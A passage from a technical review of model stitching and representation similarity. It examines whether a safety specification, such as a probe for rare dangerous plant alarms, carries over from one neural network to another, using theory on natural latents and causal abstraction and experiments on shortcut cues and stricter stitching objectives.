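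This covers a distinction however rare it is, because the agreement holds for every input and not just on average. It excludes distinctions that only the goal needs, because under diversity the task head gives any two inputs with different representations different probabilities for some answer. Diversity requires at least m + 1 answers, so the plant's two-coordinate layer, which would need three, fails the condition with only "alarm" and "no alarm". GPT-2 easily meets this requirement, with about 50,000 possible tokens and at most a few thousand coordinates. However, the result applies to the final layer, and Nielsen and colleagues say that extending their analysis to earlier layers, where stitching usually happens, would need results that nobody has yet proved.

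The guarantee also fails if the agreement is at all inexact. Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of models whose clusters of inputs are arranged in a different order around the representation space, with the answer vectors moved to match. Lengthening the answer vectors then makes both models more confident in the same answers, which reduces the divergence between their outputs without changing the representations. In one series, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The average canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map relates two representations perfectly and 0 when there is no linear relation, never rose above 0.001.

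Something similar occurs in trained networks. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with only two coordinates in the final layer on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one network the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the canonical correlation between the representations was 0.55. Practical networks have far more than two coordinates, and the two networks' outputs weren't especially close, so the experiment mainly shows that similar performance is weak evidence of similar representations.

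The divergence is a poor guide here because it weights each answer by its probability. Once a network gives "truck" nearly all the probability for a picture, the relative odds of "ship" and "horse" hardly affect the divergence, though they help determine the picture's position in the representation. Nielsen and colleagues define a stricter distance, which compares rescaled log-probabilities and uses the answer where they differ most. If this distance is below ε, their measure of dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2mε, where m is the number of coordinates. This bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2m), which is 0.25 for two coordinates and 0.0005 for a thousand. The two CIFAR-10 networks were about 1.55 apart, too far for the bound to be informative.

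Even the stricter distance averages over inputs when it compares the representations. If two networks differ by Δ in one rescaled log-probability, but only on the plant's dangerous alarms, the distance registers about Δ × √0.001, or 0.03Δ, compared with 0.001Δ for a plain average.

### Natural latents

Two models can make the same predictions with quite different *latents*, the internal variables a model uses to explain its observations. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* points out that in principle there may be no faithful mapping between the two models' latents. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when someone can guarantee that a latent in one model is recoverable from the latents of another without knowing what the other model looks like.

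Suppose the plant has a pressure gauge with reading X₁ and a thermometer with reading X₂. The old model explains both readings with a latent variable L_old, and the new model with L_new. The guarantee holds under three conditions.

- *Agreement*: both models give the same joint probabilities for X₁ and X₂.
- *Mediation*: once the latent is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent. The latent accounts for everything that the two readings have in common.
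- *Redundancy*: the latent can be computed from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

If L_old is redundant and L_new mediates, then L_old is a function of L_new. Since L_old is redundant, L_old = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Since L_new mediates, X₁ and X₂ are independent given L_new, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). Two independent quantities that are always equal must be constant, so L_old is constant once L_new is known.

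A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas is a good approximate example, because it can be estimated from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and distant chunks are nearly independent once the temperature is known. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no weaker condition is enough. If the old latent mediates and is recoverable from every mediating latent a new model could have, it must be natural, because the new model's latent could be X₁ alone or X₂ alone.

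The guarantee can cover a dangerous alarm that the task head ignores. If the gauge and the thermometer can each reveal danger alone, any new model that accounts for the dependence between them must encode the difference between dangerous and harmless alarms, however rare the danger is. If only the gauge reveals danger, there is no guarantee, because a new model could use the thermometer reading as its latent. The theorem doesn't apply to the face of a coin in a closed box, because the face doesn't affect any reading.

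The theorem may not apply to every stitched network. A classifier trained only to label alarms doesn't have to capture how the gauge and the thermometer vary together, so its representation may not mediate between them. A network trained to predict its sensors is more likely to have a representation that does. The theorem also shows only that some function recovers the old latent, not that an affine map can do so or that the map with the lowest stitching loss is the right one.

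Mediation and redundancy rarely hold exactly. Let ε_med be the error in mediation and ε_red the error in redundancy, both in bits. Then the uncertainty about L_old that remains once L_new is known is at most

ε_med + 2ε_red.

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin of unknown bias. Someone flips it 1,000 times and records whether heads or tails was more common, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two results nearly always agree. They are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly between them, and the redundancy error is about 0.058 bits. The bias therefore determines the majority result to within about 0.12 bits.

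For a common variable that is a tight guarantee. For a rare one it may guarantee nothing. A dangerous alarm occurs in one reading per thousand, so the total uncertainty about whether a given reading is dangerous is only

−0.001 log₂ 0.001 − 0.999 log₂ 0.999 ≈ 0.011 bits.

A new latent with no information about danger would therefore satisfy a bound of 0.12 bits. The engineers could use the theorem to learn something about dangerous alarms only if the combined errors were well below 0.011 bits.

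Relaxing the agreement condition causes a more serious problem. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a channel that carries a million bits. Under one hypothesis the output always copies the input, and under the other it is unrelated noise. One agent is almost certain of the copying hypothesis and gives the noise hypothesis a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰. A second agent has the opposite beliefs. About 50 bits of evidence would turn either agent's beliefs into the other's, which is tiny compared with a million. Yet the first agent's natural latent is the entire message, and the second agent's is empty.

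Commenters objected that these agents live in very different worlds, and that two networks trained on slightly different data would not diverge in this way. That may well be right for typical data, but the example shows that a hypothesis to which one model assigns almost no probability can contain nearly all the structure that another model relies on. The post suggests a partial fix, in which each agent builds its latent by resampling the observations. The two latents still differ by about a million bits in content, but what they imply about the channel differs by only about 100 bits on average. A more general bound, added later, gets worse as the number of variables grows.

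*A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* has a result that is more useful for rare cases. If the data are a mixture of several sources, and a latent stays approximately natural whatever their proportions, then it is approximately natural for each source, including one with very little weight. For the plant, the engineers could treat dangerous and harmless alarms as separate sources and require the new latent to mediate when the two are equally common. Whether an alarm is dangerous then carries a full bit of information, so a bound of 0.12 bits rules out losing it. Like reweighting, this requires labels for the dangerous cases.

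Strict redundancy also limits where the theorem applies, because it requires the latent to be nearly computable from each observation. An earlier version of the theory allowed latents with some randomness of their own. A post also titled *Natural Latents* announced a proof that whenever such a random latent exists, so does a nearly computable one, but the proof was later withdrawn because of a fatal flaw.

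### Blocks of coordinates and causal meaning

Natural latents concern what a model's variables reveal about observations. A specification may also have to hold under intervention, as when an operator sets part of a representation and expects a particular effect. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) identifies the changes of representation that are guaranteed to preserve such effects.

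One approach treats the coordinates of a representation as variables in a causal model, which predicts what happens when someone sets some of the variables by hand. Human concepts form another, simpler causal model. A *constructive causal abstraction* connects the two models by computing each concept from its own block of coordinates, and it requires two calculations to give the same result. The first sets a whole block of coordinates, computes the effects in the coordinate model, and then computes the concepts from the resulting coordinates. The second translates the block's setting into a concept value, sets that value in the concept model, and computes the effects there.

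A change of representation "preserves causal meaning" if each concept still depends on one group of coordinates and setting that group to a fixed value still has the same predicted effect on the concepts.

Let R be any invertible change of representation. Zaghw and colleagues prove that R preserves every constructive abstraction on the given blocks if and only if

R = σ ∘ D,

where D changes the values inside each block invertibly, without mixing blocks, and σ moves coordinates to new positions. If π computes a concept from a block of the old representation, the rule for the new one is π ∘ D⁻¹ ∘ σ⁻¹, with D and σ restricted to that block. Some limit on the permitted maps is essential to any result of this kind, since completely unrestricted maps can align any network with any algorithm.

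Mixing blocks can stop an intervention from working even when it destroys no information. Suppose one coordinate records whether a pump is on and another whether a valve is open. A new representation keeps the valve coordinate but replaces the pump coordinate with one that records whether the two differ. In the old representation, an operator could switch off the pump by setting its coordinate to 0. In the new one, no fixed value of the replacement coordinate always means "pump off", so the operator has to check the valve coordinate and copy its value into the replacement.

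The theorem's condition may be stricter than a particular goal requires. A change that mixes blocks must break some abstraction, but it can preserve others. For instance, if a concept depends only on whether two binary coordinates differ, flipping both whenever a third coordinate is 1 doesn't affect it. Engineers who care about one specification could therefore accept some maps that the theorem excludes, provided they checked that specification directly.

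The assumptions are strong. Both causal models are deterministic, the blocks and the abstraction are given and exact, and interventions set complete blocks. R is also invertible, so it cannot collapse two states into one, however rare they are. But the guarantee covers only the concepts in the simple model. If that model has only the concept "alarm", it gives dangerous and harmless alarms the same value, and the abstraction is preserved even though it never represented the difference.

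Swapping the coin's heads and tails is an invertible change within one block, so by the theorem it also preserves causal meaning. This is correct as long as the engineers update the rule for which state counts as heads. If they apply the old rule to the swapped state, the goal reverses. The theorem assumes that R is known, whereas a stitching map is an attempt to find it.

Zaghw and colleagues estimated such maps in a small synthetic experiment. They generated data from two concepts and two nuisance variables, and trained autoencoders (networks that compress an input and reconstruct it) to represent the data in two blocks of two coordinates each. They trained one reference network and ten others, and kept the four others that reconstructed the data well. They fitted affine maps between blocks using the networks' representations of the same inputs. They then set a concept to a chosen value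 by editing the relevant block in the reference network, mapped the edited block into the other networks, and compared the decoded output with the exact output for that value.

The error was about 0.007 in the reference network and between 0.009 and 0.012 in the four others, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always guessing the average. So the edits carried over to those four worked nearly as well as the originals. But the networks' design matched the way the data were made, and the six discarded networks were not tested. The concept values were also spread evenly over their range, so the experiment could not show whether the fitted maps misplace rare values.

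## Controlled experiments on networks that use different information

In theory, two networks can give the same answers while representing their inputs quite differently. The early stitching results suggested that trained networks rarely do so.

In 2021, Bansal and colleagues described two extreme scenarios. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every training run produces an internal representation incompatible with the others. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, all successful networks learn roughly the same representation. The stitching penalties they measured were low, which fitted the second scenario, and stayed low at every layer even when the two networks had learned from entirely separate sets of images. They expected that two networks with very different internal representations would fail to stitch in this way.

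In one of their experiments, they trained a network only to tell animals from objects, then stitched its early layers into a network that sorts the same photographs into ten classes. The first half of the animal-object network's layers worked about as well as the ten-class network's own. Training on a coarse label had not removed the finer differences from those layers, which is encouraging when a goal needs more detail than the training task. For example, a plant network trained only to detect alarms might still separate dangerous alarms from harmless ones in its early layers.

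### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposed that networks trained on different kinds of data, such as photographs and text, are converging on a single statistical model of reality. Its evidence included stitching experiments. In one earlier experiment it cites, a linear map connected a vision network to a language model well enough for the pair to caption images.

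They expect convergence because a network that must do many tasks has fewer suitable representations to choose from, because larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and because training favours simple solutions. They also derive it mathematically for an idealised world. There, certain networks that learn which observations occur together end up with a similarity between observations a and b equal, up to a constant, to

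K(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together in time. This quantity is the same for pictures and for words, provided each kind of observation preserves all the information in the underlying event. A thermometer and a pressure gauge do not meet that condition, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real sensors may not.

Huh and colleagues mainly used Wikipedia pictures and their captions. For each picture, they found the other pictures closest to it in a vision network's representation. For its caption, they found the other captions closest to it in a language model's representation. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. Better language models scored higher, but the score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference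 between the representations.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) questioned this trend in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They pointed out that wide networks score higher on some similarity measures by chance, and that deep networks do too when researchers report the best match among all pairs of layers. They estimated the chance level by shuffling which inputs were paired, and corrected for it. The trend then largely disappeared from measures that compare the whole arrangement of inputs, but the overlap between near neighbours remained.

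Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested that overlap on more data in *Back into Plato's Cave*. As the pool of candidates grew from 1,024 to 15 million, the share of the ten nearest neighbours that image and text networks had in common fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The share held steady when the number of neighbours compared grew in proportion to the pool. They conclude that the networks agree on broad categories but arrange the details within each category differently.

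In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) compared the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs together. More capable networks shared more of the same links, but agreed much less on their lengths. However, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that about 88% of the shared links join an input to its nearest neighbour, so this measure mostly repeats the local one. They also argue that the correction for chance can itself remove a global trend, and that ten neighbours cover a shorter distance in a larger pool, which explains at least part of the drop that Koepke and colleagues saw. They consider global convergence an open question.

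If dangerous and harmless alarms both belong to the broad category "alarm", the difference between them could be the kind of detail on which the measured agreement is weakest. However, these figures come from comparing vision with language. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement stayed high between networks trained on the same kind of data, so two plant networks with the same sensors might agree much more.

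*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models had more similar representations than trained ones, which suggests that part of the similarity between networks comes from shared design rather than from learning about the world. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that without a stronger criterion for what a representation is about, researchers may mistake a spurious correlation for a shared picture of reality.

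### Colour and shape

In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) tested whether stitching can detect that kind of mistake. They built pairs of networks that relied on different *cues*, which are input patterns, such as colour or shape, that a network uses to reach its answer. A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the label only in the training data, so a network that uses one can fail on other data.

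They made four sets of images from handwritten digits:

- *Correlated*: each digit has its own background colour, such as red for every 0 and green for every 1, so either cue gives the label.
- *Digit*: the background colours are random, and the label is the digit.
- *Colour*: the digits are random, and the label is the background colour.
- *Colour-Only*: there is a patch of colour and no digit, and the label is the colour.

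Smith and colleagues trained networks on each set. Most were ResNet-18s, a common image classifier whose layers are grouped into blocks, and the researchers joined these at five depths.

The stitching map was a *1×1 convolution* with a normalisation step before and after it. A representation in this kind of network is a stack of small grids called channels, each of which records how strongly some pattern appears at each position in the image. A 1×1 convolution replaces the values at each position with weighted sums of the channels' values at that position, using the same weights everywhere, so it can mix channels but can't move information between positions. Before the second block there are 64 channels of 7 × 7 positions, so the map has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights. An unrestricted linear map between all 3,136 values would have nearly ten million.

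Two networks count as *compatible* at a layer if the stitched network is at least as accurate as the end network alone. On Correlated images, the Digit network alone scored 97.8%. The stitched network scored 99.9% when the Colour network was in front, joined before the first block, and did equally well with the Colour-Only network in front. Every front network was compatible with the Digit network at all five depths. Under the usual interpretation, this means that networks that classify by colour hold the same information as one that classifies by shape.

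The scores also suggest that a front network can improve the result without having the better representation. The Colour-Only front raised the Digit network's accuracy, and the Digit front raised the Colour-Only network's accuracy from 68.6% to 98.5%. If improvement implied a better representation, each network's representation would have to be better than the other's. Even stitching the Digit network to itself raised its accuracy from 97.8% to 99.5%. The map was evidently doing more than translating, and may have learned to use the background colours that the Digit network had learned to ignore.

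This experiment may not have kept shape information from the Digit network. A network trained on colour may still preserve shape information, especially in its early layers, and the map could have extracted it. The Digit network would then have received the kind of information it normally uses.

Smith and colleagues closed the loophole by training and testing the map on plain colour patches, with a Colour-Only network in front and a network trained on greyscale digits at the end. The patches contain no digits, yet the stitched network was 100% accurate at every depth. The end network was 99.0% accurate on real digits. The map had learned to turn patches of each colour into activations that the end network classifies as a different digit.

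Suppose the old network in this experiment carried a specification to report every 7. If the specification responded to the mapped activations as the task head does, it would report every patch of one colour, though none of them contains a 7.

### Noise, photographs and birdsong

Smith and colleagues then used ResNet-50, a larger design, and harder data. In one experiment they replaced the front network with *clustered noise*, which consists of a random point for each of 1,000 classes and many noisy copies of each point. Another experiment used *Stylized ImageNet*, a version of the ImageNet photographs in which local texture no longer indicates the class. A network trained on it has to rely more on shape, whereas networks trained on ordinary photographs tend to rely on texture. They also used a network trained to recognise ten kinds of bird from spectrograms, which are pictures of sound.

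The table gives the share of first guesses that were correct, from the earliest join to the latest.

| Front | End network | Data used to train and test the map | Stitched accuracy | End network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise | ImageNet | Noise clusters | 4.77% and 4.11% before the first two blocks, then 96.59% to 100% | 76.13% on photographs |
| ImageNet | Stylized | Ordinary photographs | 58.39% to 74.34% | 60.18% on the same photographs |
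| Stylized | ImageNet | Stylized photographs | 10.61% to 49.17% | 76.13% on ordinary photographs |
| ImageNet | Birdsong | Photographs from ten classes | 15.40% to 88.40% | 77.98% on birdsong |

Both of the paper's results tables have the ImageNet network in front, although one sentence suggests that the birdsong network was. The 77.98% figure is the birdsong network's accuracy on its own task.

The birdsong result is less surprising than it sounds. On first guesses, the stitched network beat the comparison score only at the last join, where all that remains of the birdsong network is a linear classifier with ten outputs. A trainable linear map followed by such a layer can imitate almost any linear classifier, so the birdsong network contributes very little, and the 88.40% mainly shows that an ImageNet network separates ten kinds of photograph well.

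The noise result is harder to dismiss because the stitched network was already 96.59% accurate when the map fed into the third block, with many of the end network's layers still to come. Those layers had learned to process photographs, but they also classified the noise points correctly.

The ImageNet and Stylized networks were compatible from the third block onwards when the ImageNet network was in front. This is weaker evidence that stitching overlooks a difference in information, because a network that prefers texture may still represent shape. Smith and colleagues say that these harder cases have no clear ground truth, and they base their claims on the coloured digits.

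They also stitched a digit network to itself and shifted the training labels by one, so that the correct answer for an image of a 0 was "1". The map learned the shifted labels with little or no loss of accuracy at the later joins, though performance sometimes suffered at the early ones. A 1×1 convolution is therefore flexible enough to swap whole classes. In ordinary stitching the labels prevent this, because swapping two classes would produce wrong answers, but they still allow swaps between two kinds of input that share a label, such as dangerous and harmless alarms in a network that only detects alarms.

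The problem also occurs outside classifiers. Smith and colleagues joined an encoder trained on pictures of clothing to a decoder trained to draw digits, and the combined network turned pictures of clothing into recognisable digits.

### The cluster explanation

Smith and colleagues suggest that these stitches succeed because the front representations form well-separated clusters. The map only has to move each cluster to a place where the end network gives the right label, whether the clusters came from colours, photographs or a random number generator. On this view, a successful stitch is no evidence of convergence, because noise can be stitched into an ImageNet network even though the two share no picture of reality. This doesn't affect the separate evidence from near neighbours.

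To test the explanation, they widened the noise around each cluster. Accuracy in a digit network fell as expected, but only from 99.7% to 96.0% as the noise radius doubled from 0.5 to 1.0. This is weak support, because the clusters probably hardly overlapped even at the widest setting. Each coordinate of a cluster's centre is a random number between 0 and 1, so with about 2,000 coordinates, two centres are typically about 18 units apart. Noise of size 1 moves a point only about one unit along the line between them. The procedure also cuts off values below 0 and above 1, which barely changes the separation. The fall in accuracy may instead reflect the limits of the small map and its training.

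The same kind of noise gave less than 5% accuracy at the first two joins of the ImageNet network, so separate clusters can't be the whole explanation either. The map must also be able to move the clusters to suitable places, and whether it can seems to depend on the layer.

Untrained front networks provide better support for the cluster explanation. Colours stay well separated even after passing through layers with random weights. A linear probe identified them perfectly at every depth of an untrained ResNet-18, but its accuracy on greyscale digits fell from 98% at the first join to 83% at the last. Stitching an untrained front network into the greyscale digit network gave 100% accuracy on colour patches, as the explanation predicts.

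This matters because Bansal and colleagues had used untrained front networks to check that their maps weren't doing the task themselves. A good score for an untrained network suggests that stitching reveals little about what the trained one learned. Smith and colleagues reply that Bansal and colleagues never required the check, and that the untrained networks' good scores strengthen Smith and colleagues' own argument. Both points are reasonable, but the check is clearly worth running, and its result depends on the data. With digits on random backgrounds, an untrained front network of another design, VGG19, did worse at deeper joins, as it should. On Correlated images, it did better than the trained Digit network's own early layers.

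Passing the check would still show only that the cue takes some training to extract, not that two networks use the same cue. Attempts at a stronger test include low-rank maps between recurrent networks and a stricter training objective designed to answer Smith and colleagues.

### Ordinary stitching

The experiments with colour patches, noise and birdsong all train the map on a task the end network was never trained on. They show that a small map and a frozen end network can together label things unrelated to anything the end network learned, so a low loss can't establish shared meaning by itself. This doesn't show that maps behave the same way when both networks receive the same inputs and have the same task. Smith and colleagues acknowledge leaving the usual setting and say they had to do so to rule out leaks.

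The experiment on Correlated images is closer to the usual setting, but its colour networks may have passed on some shape information. So neither experiment shows on its own that an ordinary stitching map turns colour into shape. A more direct test would show the stitched network a 7 on the background used for 3s. If it answered "3", the map would have been passing on colour information.

However, the Correlated experiment alone weakens the inference from low loss to preserved goal-relevant distinctions. The map could have achieved the same accuracy by passing on colour, shape or both, and a specification about shape would be useless if the map passed on only colour.

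These experiments don't show how often ordinary pairs of networks differ, because Smith and colleagues created the differences deliberately. Two networks trained on the same data may well rely on the same cue. Huh and colleagues treat the preference for simple solutions as a reason to expect convergence, rather than shortcuts, as Smith and colleagues do. Both could be right if networks converge on the same shortcuts.

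A map can't create information, so a successful stitch shows that the front network's representation contains enough information to give the answers. The noise clusters contained enough because each cluster was a class.

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, trained 16 small ResNets of different lengths on the same ten classes of photographs. They stitched every ordered pair, joining each block of the front network to each block of the end network. Accuracy was high whenever the front layer was at least as far through its network, proportionally, as the end layer was through its own. Even late layers stitched successfully into much earlier ones, which was puzzling because they had expected each layer to match only one or two layers at a similar depth. Untrained networks generally gave low accuracy, so the stitching map wasn't simply learning the task.

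Hernandez and colleagues consider two explanations. Late layers may keep most of the detail in the image, contrary to the common view that networks discard it. Or the map may produce activations that are unlike those the end network normally receives but still lead to the right answer. They also note that if late layers do discard everything except the class, the result is to be expected, because the class is all that the map has to pass on.

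To look for evidence of the second explanation, they trained other maps to reproduce the end network's normal activations. The ordinary maps' output was usually further from those activations, but not by the many orders of magnitude they had predicted, so they drew no conclusion. When they stitched later layers into the first layer, which receives the image, the maps produced pictures that had less detail the deeper the front layer was.

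That loss of detail matters for a specification written on an early layer. If the map reads from a late layer of the new network that retains only "alarm", it could give the early layer the same typical alarm pattern every time, and the specification could not pick out the dangerous alarms.

### Failed stitches

A failed stitch is also ambiguous, because a suitable map may not exist or training may not have found it. Smith and colleagues had trouble stitching noise into one VGG19 network, so they repeated the training from different random starting points. Accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%, though the end network and the type of data stayed the same. In their ImageNet experiments, they trained the maps for only 20 passes through the data without tuning the settings, and they suggest that some of the early joins might have worked with longer training.

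Stitching results also depend on the training objective. Hernandez and colleagues trained some maps to reproduce the end network's normal activations and others to perform the task. The first kind did not reach high task accuracy even after 30 passes through the data, while the second reached about 90% after four. The same layers would have looked incompatible if only the first kind had been tested.

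Stitching may also fail because the front network isn't very good at the task. The Stylized network's best result in front of the ImageNet network was 49.17%, far below the comparison score of 76.13%. But the Stylized network classified only 56.18% of stylized photographs correctly by itself. Smith and colleagues attribute the failure largely to this gap in performance, since a front network that separates the classes poorly gives the map less information about them.

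Whether the networks count as compatible also depends on the score used for comparison. The ImageNet network alone classified only 7.15% of the stylized photographs correctly, and compared with that score, the Stylized network was compatible at every join. Engineers who find a high stitching loss should therefore retrain the map from several starting points and check how well the front network does the task alone before they conclude that its representation lacks something the old network needs.

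## Experiments with stricter stitching objectives

Smith and colleagues mostly trained their stitching maps to produce the correct labels, and a map that turns patches of colour into digit activations can do that perfectly. Other researchers have since asked whether a stitch with a stricter objective, or one trained on better-chosen inputs, would fail when two networks rely on different cues. Such a stitch would still not be enough for a specification, which may depend on a distinction that neither network's task requires.

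### Four objectives

For an input x, let p_k(x) be the probability that the end network gives to answer k when it runs normally, and let q_k(x) be the probability that the stitched network gives to the same answer. Let h_l(x) be the end network's normal representation at layer l, and ĥ_l(x) the stitched network's representation at that layer. The stitching map's output is ĥ_j(x), where j is the layer at which the networks are joined. Each objective below is averaged over the training inputs, and the map is adjusted to minimise that average. Double bars denote the length of a vector.

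1. *Hard label matching* minimises −log q_y(x), where y is the correct label.
2. *Soft label matching* minimises −Σ p_k(x) log q_k(x), summed over the answers k. The stitched network has to reproduce the end network's probabilities, including its mistakes.
3. *Direct matching* minimises ‖ĥ_j(x) − h_j(x)‖, so the map has to reproduce the end network's representation at the join.
4. *Functional latent alignment* minimises Σ c_l ‖ĥ_l(x) − h_l(x)‖ / ‖h_l(x)‖, summed over the layers from the join to the last one before the task head. The weights c_l add up to 1 and are normally equal.

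Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg introduced the fourth objective in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, and the others are older. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021), Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues called both of the first two objectives *task loss matching* because their results were so highly correlated. Athanasiadis and colleagues found that the two can behave differently and so treat them separately.

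Hard label matching does not penalize changes to the representation that leave the right answer in place, such as merging the two kinds of alarm in a network that only detects alarms. Soft label matching is slightly stricter. Suppose the old network gives "alarm" a probability of 0.999 for dangerous alarms and 0.97 for harmless ones. A map that puts dangerous alarms where the harmless ones belong adds about 0.026 nats to the loss on each dangerous alarm. If one reading in a thousand is a dangerous alarm, the average loss rises by 0.000026 nats, too little for an engineer to notice.

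Direct matching can be too strict about errors in coordinates that the later layers never use, and too lenient about small errors at the join that those layers amplify. Functional latent alignment is a compromise that penalises an error at the join and again at each later layer it reaches, so errors that the later layers amplify count for more than errors they ignore.

### Activations the end network never produces

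Hernandez and colleagues suspected that task-trained maps produce activations unlike the end network's normal ones, but their distance measurements were inconclusive. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity looked for better evidence.

They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, varying only the random starting weights within each group. They then stitched every layer to every other layer, both within a network and between networks of the same design, and counted two layers as similar if the stitched network was accurate. A sensible measure should rate each layer as most similar to itself within a network, and as most similar to the layer at the same position when comparing two networks of the same design. The table shows how often each measure did so. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which involves no stitching, compares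 how similar each pair of inputs is in one representation with how similar the pair is in the other.

| Measure | ResNet, same network | ResNet, two networks | Transformer, same network | Transformer, two networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitch trained on the task | 63.75% | 35.28% | 24.17% | 10.00% |
| Stitch by direct matching | 100% | 66.39% | 100% | 11.85% |
| CKA | 100% | 96.11% | 100% | 34.81% |
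| Random guessing | 12.5% | 12.5% | 8.3% | 8.3% |

In three out of four cases, task-trained stitching measured a transformer layer as more similar to some other layer than to itself. The maps started from the direct-matching solution, which never produces this error, so the task training must have introduced it.

To find out what the training had changed, Balogh and Jelasity built a detector for each layer. They trained it to classify the layer's normal activations, then fine-tuned it to give a different score to activations from unrelated images. They measured how well that score separated the stitched activations from normal ones, on a scale where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means complete separation. For task-trained stitches, separation was complete in most cases, even though the stitched networks were usually very accurate. The main exceptions were early layers stitched to themselves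 or to their counterparts. Some layers received abnormal activations even when stitched to themselves, although leaving the activations unchanged would have been a perfect solution.

A small but consistent shift is enough to separate the activations completely, even if they remain close together. This may be why Hernandez and colleagues found only moderate differences in distance.

With direct matching, by contrast, the activations looked abnormal to the detector only where accuracy was low. As Balogh and Jelasity removed dimensions from a representation, the direct-matching score also tracked the accuracy of a linear probe for the image classes. The average rank correlations were 0.86 to 0.92 across three datasets and both designs, compared with 0.63 to 0.90 for CKA. However, the probes predicted the task labels, so the result doesn't show that the direct-matching score would reflect the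 loss of a distinction outside the task.

The abnormal activations matter for a specification carried over from the old network because engineers fit and test its probe on activations that network produces. If the map sends the new network's representations outside that set, the probe still returns a score, but nobody has checked what the score means. Direct matching reduces this risk, though it did barely better than chance at matching layers between transformers, and all the evidence comes from image classifiers.

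### Inputs that look identical to the front network

Two networks can use different cues even when the stitched activations look normal. If every cat image in the training data has a red pixel in the corner, a stitching map can turn one network's "red pixel" activation into a normal "cat" activation in the other. Exposing this requires images that contain only the pixel or only the cat.

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, devised a way to do it without knowing which cues matter. They define *identically represented inputs* as different inputs to which a network gives almost the same representation. For a network f and an original input x, the new input x′ has to satisfy

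‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖ ≤ δ

for some small δ. To find one, they start from random pixels and repeatedly adjust them to bring f(x′) closer to f(x). The result matches x in whatever the network's representation records, and is otherwise left largely to chance. Feather and colleagues (2023) studied such inputs under the name *model metamers*, after the term in colour vision for physically different lights that look the same.

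Nanda and colleagues then give x and x′ to a second network and use CKA to measure how similar its representations of them are. They argue that comparing networks on ordinary inputs can't show whether they ignore the same things, because finding out what a network ignores requires changing the input and observing the effect. Two ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights had a CKA of 0.967 on ordinary images. When images were generated to match the originals in one network's representation, the other network's score was 0.605 in one direction and 0.562 in the other. The two networks classified 52% of the generated images the same way in the first direction and 35% in the second.

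The networks agreed much more after *adversarial training*, which means training on images altered slightly to cause mistakes. The scores for two such networks were 0.934 and 0.939, and they gave the same answer about 90% of the time. But when Nanda and colleagues searched for the generated images on which the second network differed most, all scores fell below 0.1, even between the adversarially trained networks. So whether two networks seem to ignore the same things depends heavily on whether researchers pick the test images at random or search for the worst ones.

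Athanasiadis and colleagues replace each training image with one that the front network represents identically at the join, which they generate by adjusting random noise over 200 steps. They train the stitching map on the generated images and test the stitched network on ordinary ones.

Suppose the front network relies on the red pixel. An image generated from a photograph of a cat will reproduce the pixel's effect on the front network, but it needn't contain anything like a cat. The end network, which was trained to recognise objects, may classify it as a frog. Soft label matching then trains the map to turn the "red pixel" representation into "frog". On a real photograph of a cat with a red pixel, the stitched network outputs "frog" while the end network outputs "cat". If both networks had relied on the same features of the cat, the generated image would have contained those features and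 the two outputs would have agreed.

Hard label matching can't benefit from this method, because it never uses the end network's response to the generated image. The label is still "cat" and the front network's representation hardly changes, so the map learns nearly the same thing as it does from ordinary images. Athanasiadis and colleagues therefore used hard label matching as a control. It gave similar results on ordinary and generated images, so the generated images had kept the information that the front network uses.

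### From identical networks to shortcuts

In the main experiment, Athanasiadis and colleagues used a single end network, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with four front networks that should be progressively less like it:

- the end network itself
- a network trained in the same way from different starting weights
- a network trained first without labels, followed by a classifier trained with them
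- a network trained on images with added pixels whose colour gives away the class

The last network is barely better than chance on CIFAR-10 images without the added pixels. For that network, the researchers trained and tested the map on images with the pixels, so that both networks had access to the cue they rely on. They stitched at nine depths and measured *agreement*, which compares the two networks' probabilities for each image:

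agreement = Σ p_k q_k / max(Σ p_k², Σ q_k²).

This equals 1 when the probabilities are identical. It is stricter than accuracy because it also registers when two networks make different mistakes.

Under ordinary stitching, all four objectives gave high agreement in the deep layers, even for the shortcut network, so Smith and colleagues' misleading result doesn't come only from training on labels. With generated images, the shortcut network's agreement fell quickly to chance under the three objectives that use the end network's responses. Agreement also fell more sharply at each step down the list, as expected. Soft label matching and functional latent alignment gave similar results, while direct matching gave consistently lower agreement.

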